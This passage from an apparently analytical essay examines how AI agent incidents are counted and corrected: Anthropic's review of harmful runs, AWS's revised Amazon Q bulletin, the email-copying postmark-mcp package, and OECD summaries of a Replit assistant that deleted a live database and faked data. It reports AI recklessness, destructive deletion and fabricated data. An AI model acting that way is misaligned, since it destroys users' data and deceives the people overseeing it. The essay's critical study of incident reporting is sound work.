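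Anthropic's review is unusual in giving both the number of runs examined and the number that went wrong. It found 6 harmful runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate isn't an estimate for ordinary assistants, because these models were instructed to break into something. The first search also missed the set of records that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, but it used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, so the result depends partly on how well Claude detects its own mistakes.

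Companies also revise their accounts of incidents. In the first version of its bulletin, on 23 July 2025, AWS said that somebody had "attempted" an unapproved change and that it hadn't affected any users. Two days later, AWS said it had distributed the malicious code to customers. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' alignment, but by September it had also identified biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Both companies deserve credit for publishing the corrections, but anyone who read only the first versions would have drawn the wrong lesson.

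Outsiders make mistakes too. Koi estimated that postmark-mcp was copying 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total and says the developer uploaded the package only two days before the harmful version, so Koi's claim that the package had earned trust over months can't be right.

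Incident databases can add further errors, which would carry over into any count based on their entries. OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025) credits "safeguards" with preventing damage, but AWS credits a syntax error. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered his data. The OECD labels its summaries of both incidents as AI-generated.

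Hindsight affects some of the table's answers more than others. The Replit and Anthropic answers are the most reliable, because somebody had stated the rule before the incident. The postmark-mcp answer is the weakest, because a rule about hidden recipients is easy to write once you know the trick. The table also leaves out the drawbacks of each rule. A ban on deletions would have saved Lemkin's database, but it would also have stopped his assistant from clearing out test data on days when nothing went wrong, which incident reports don't cover.
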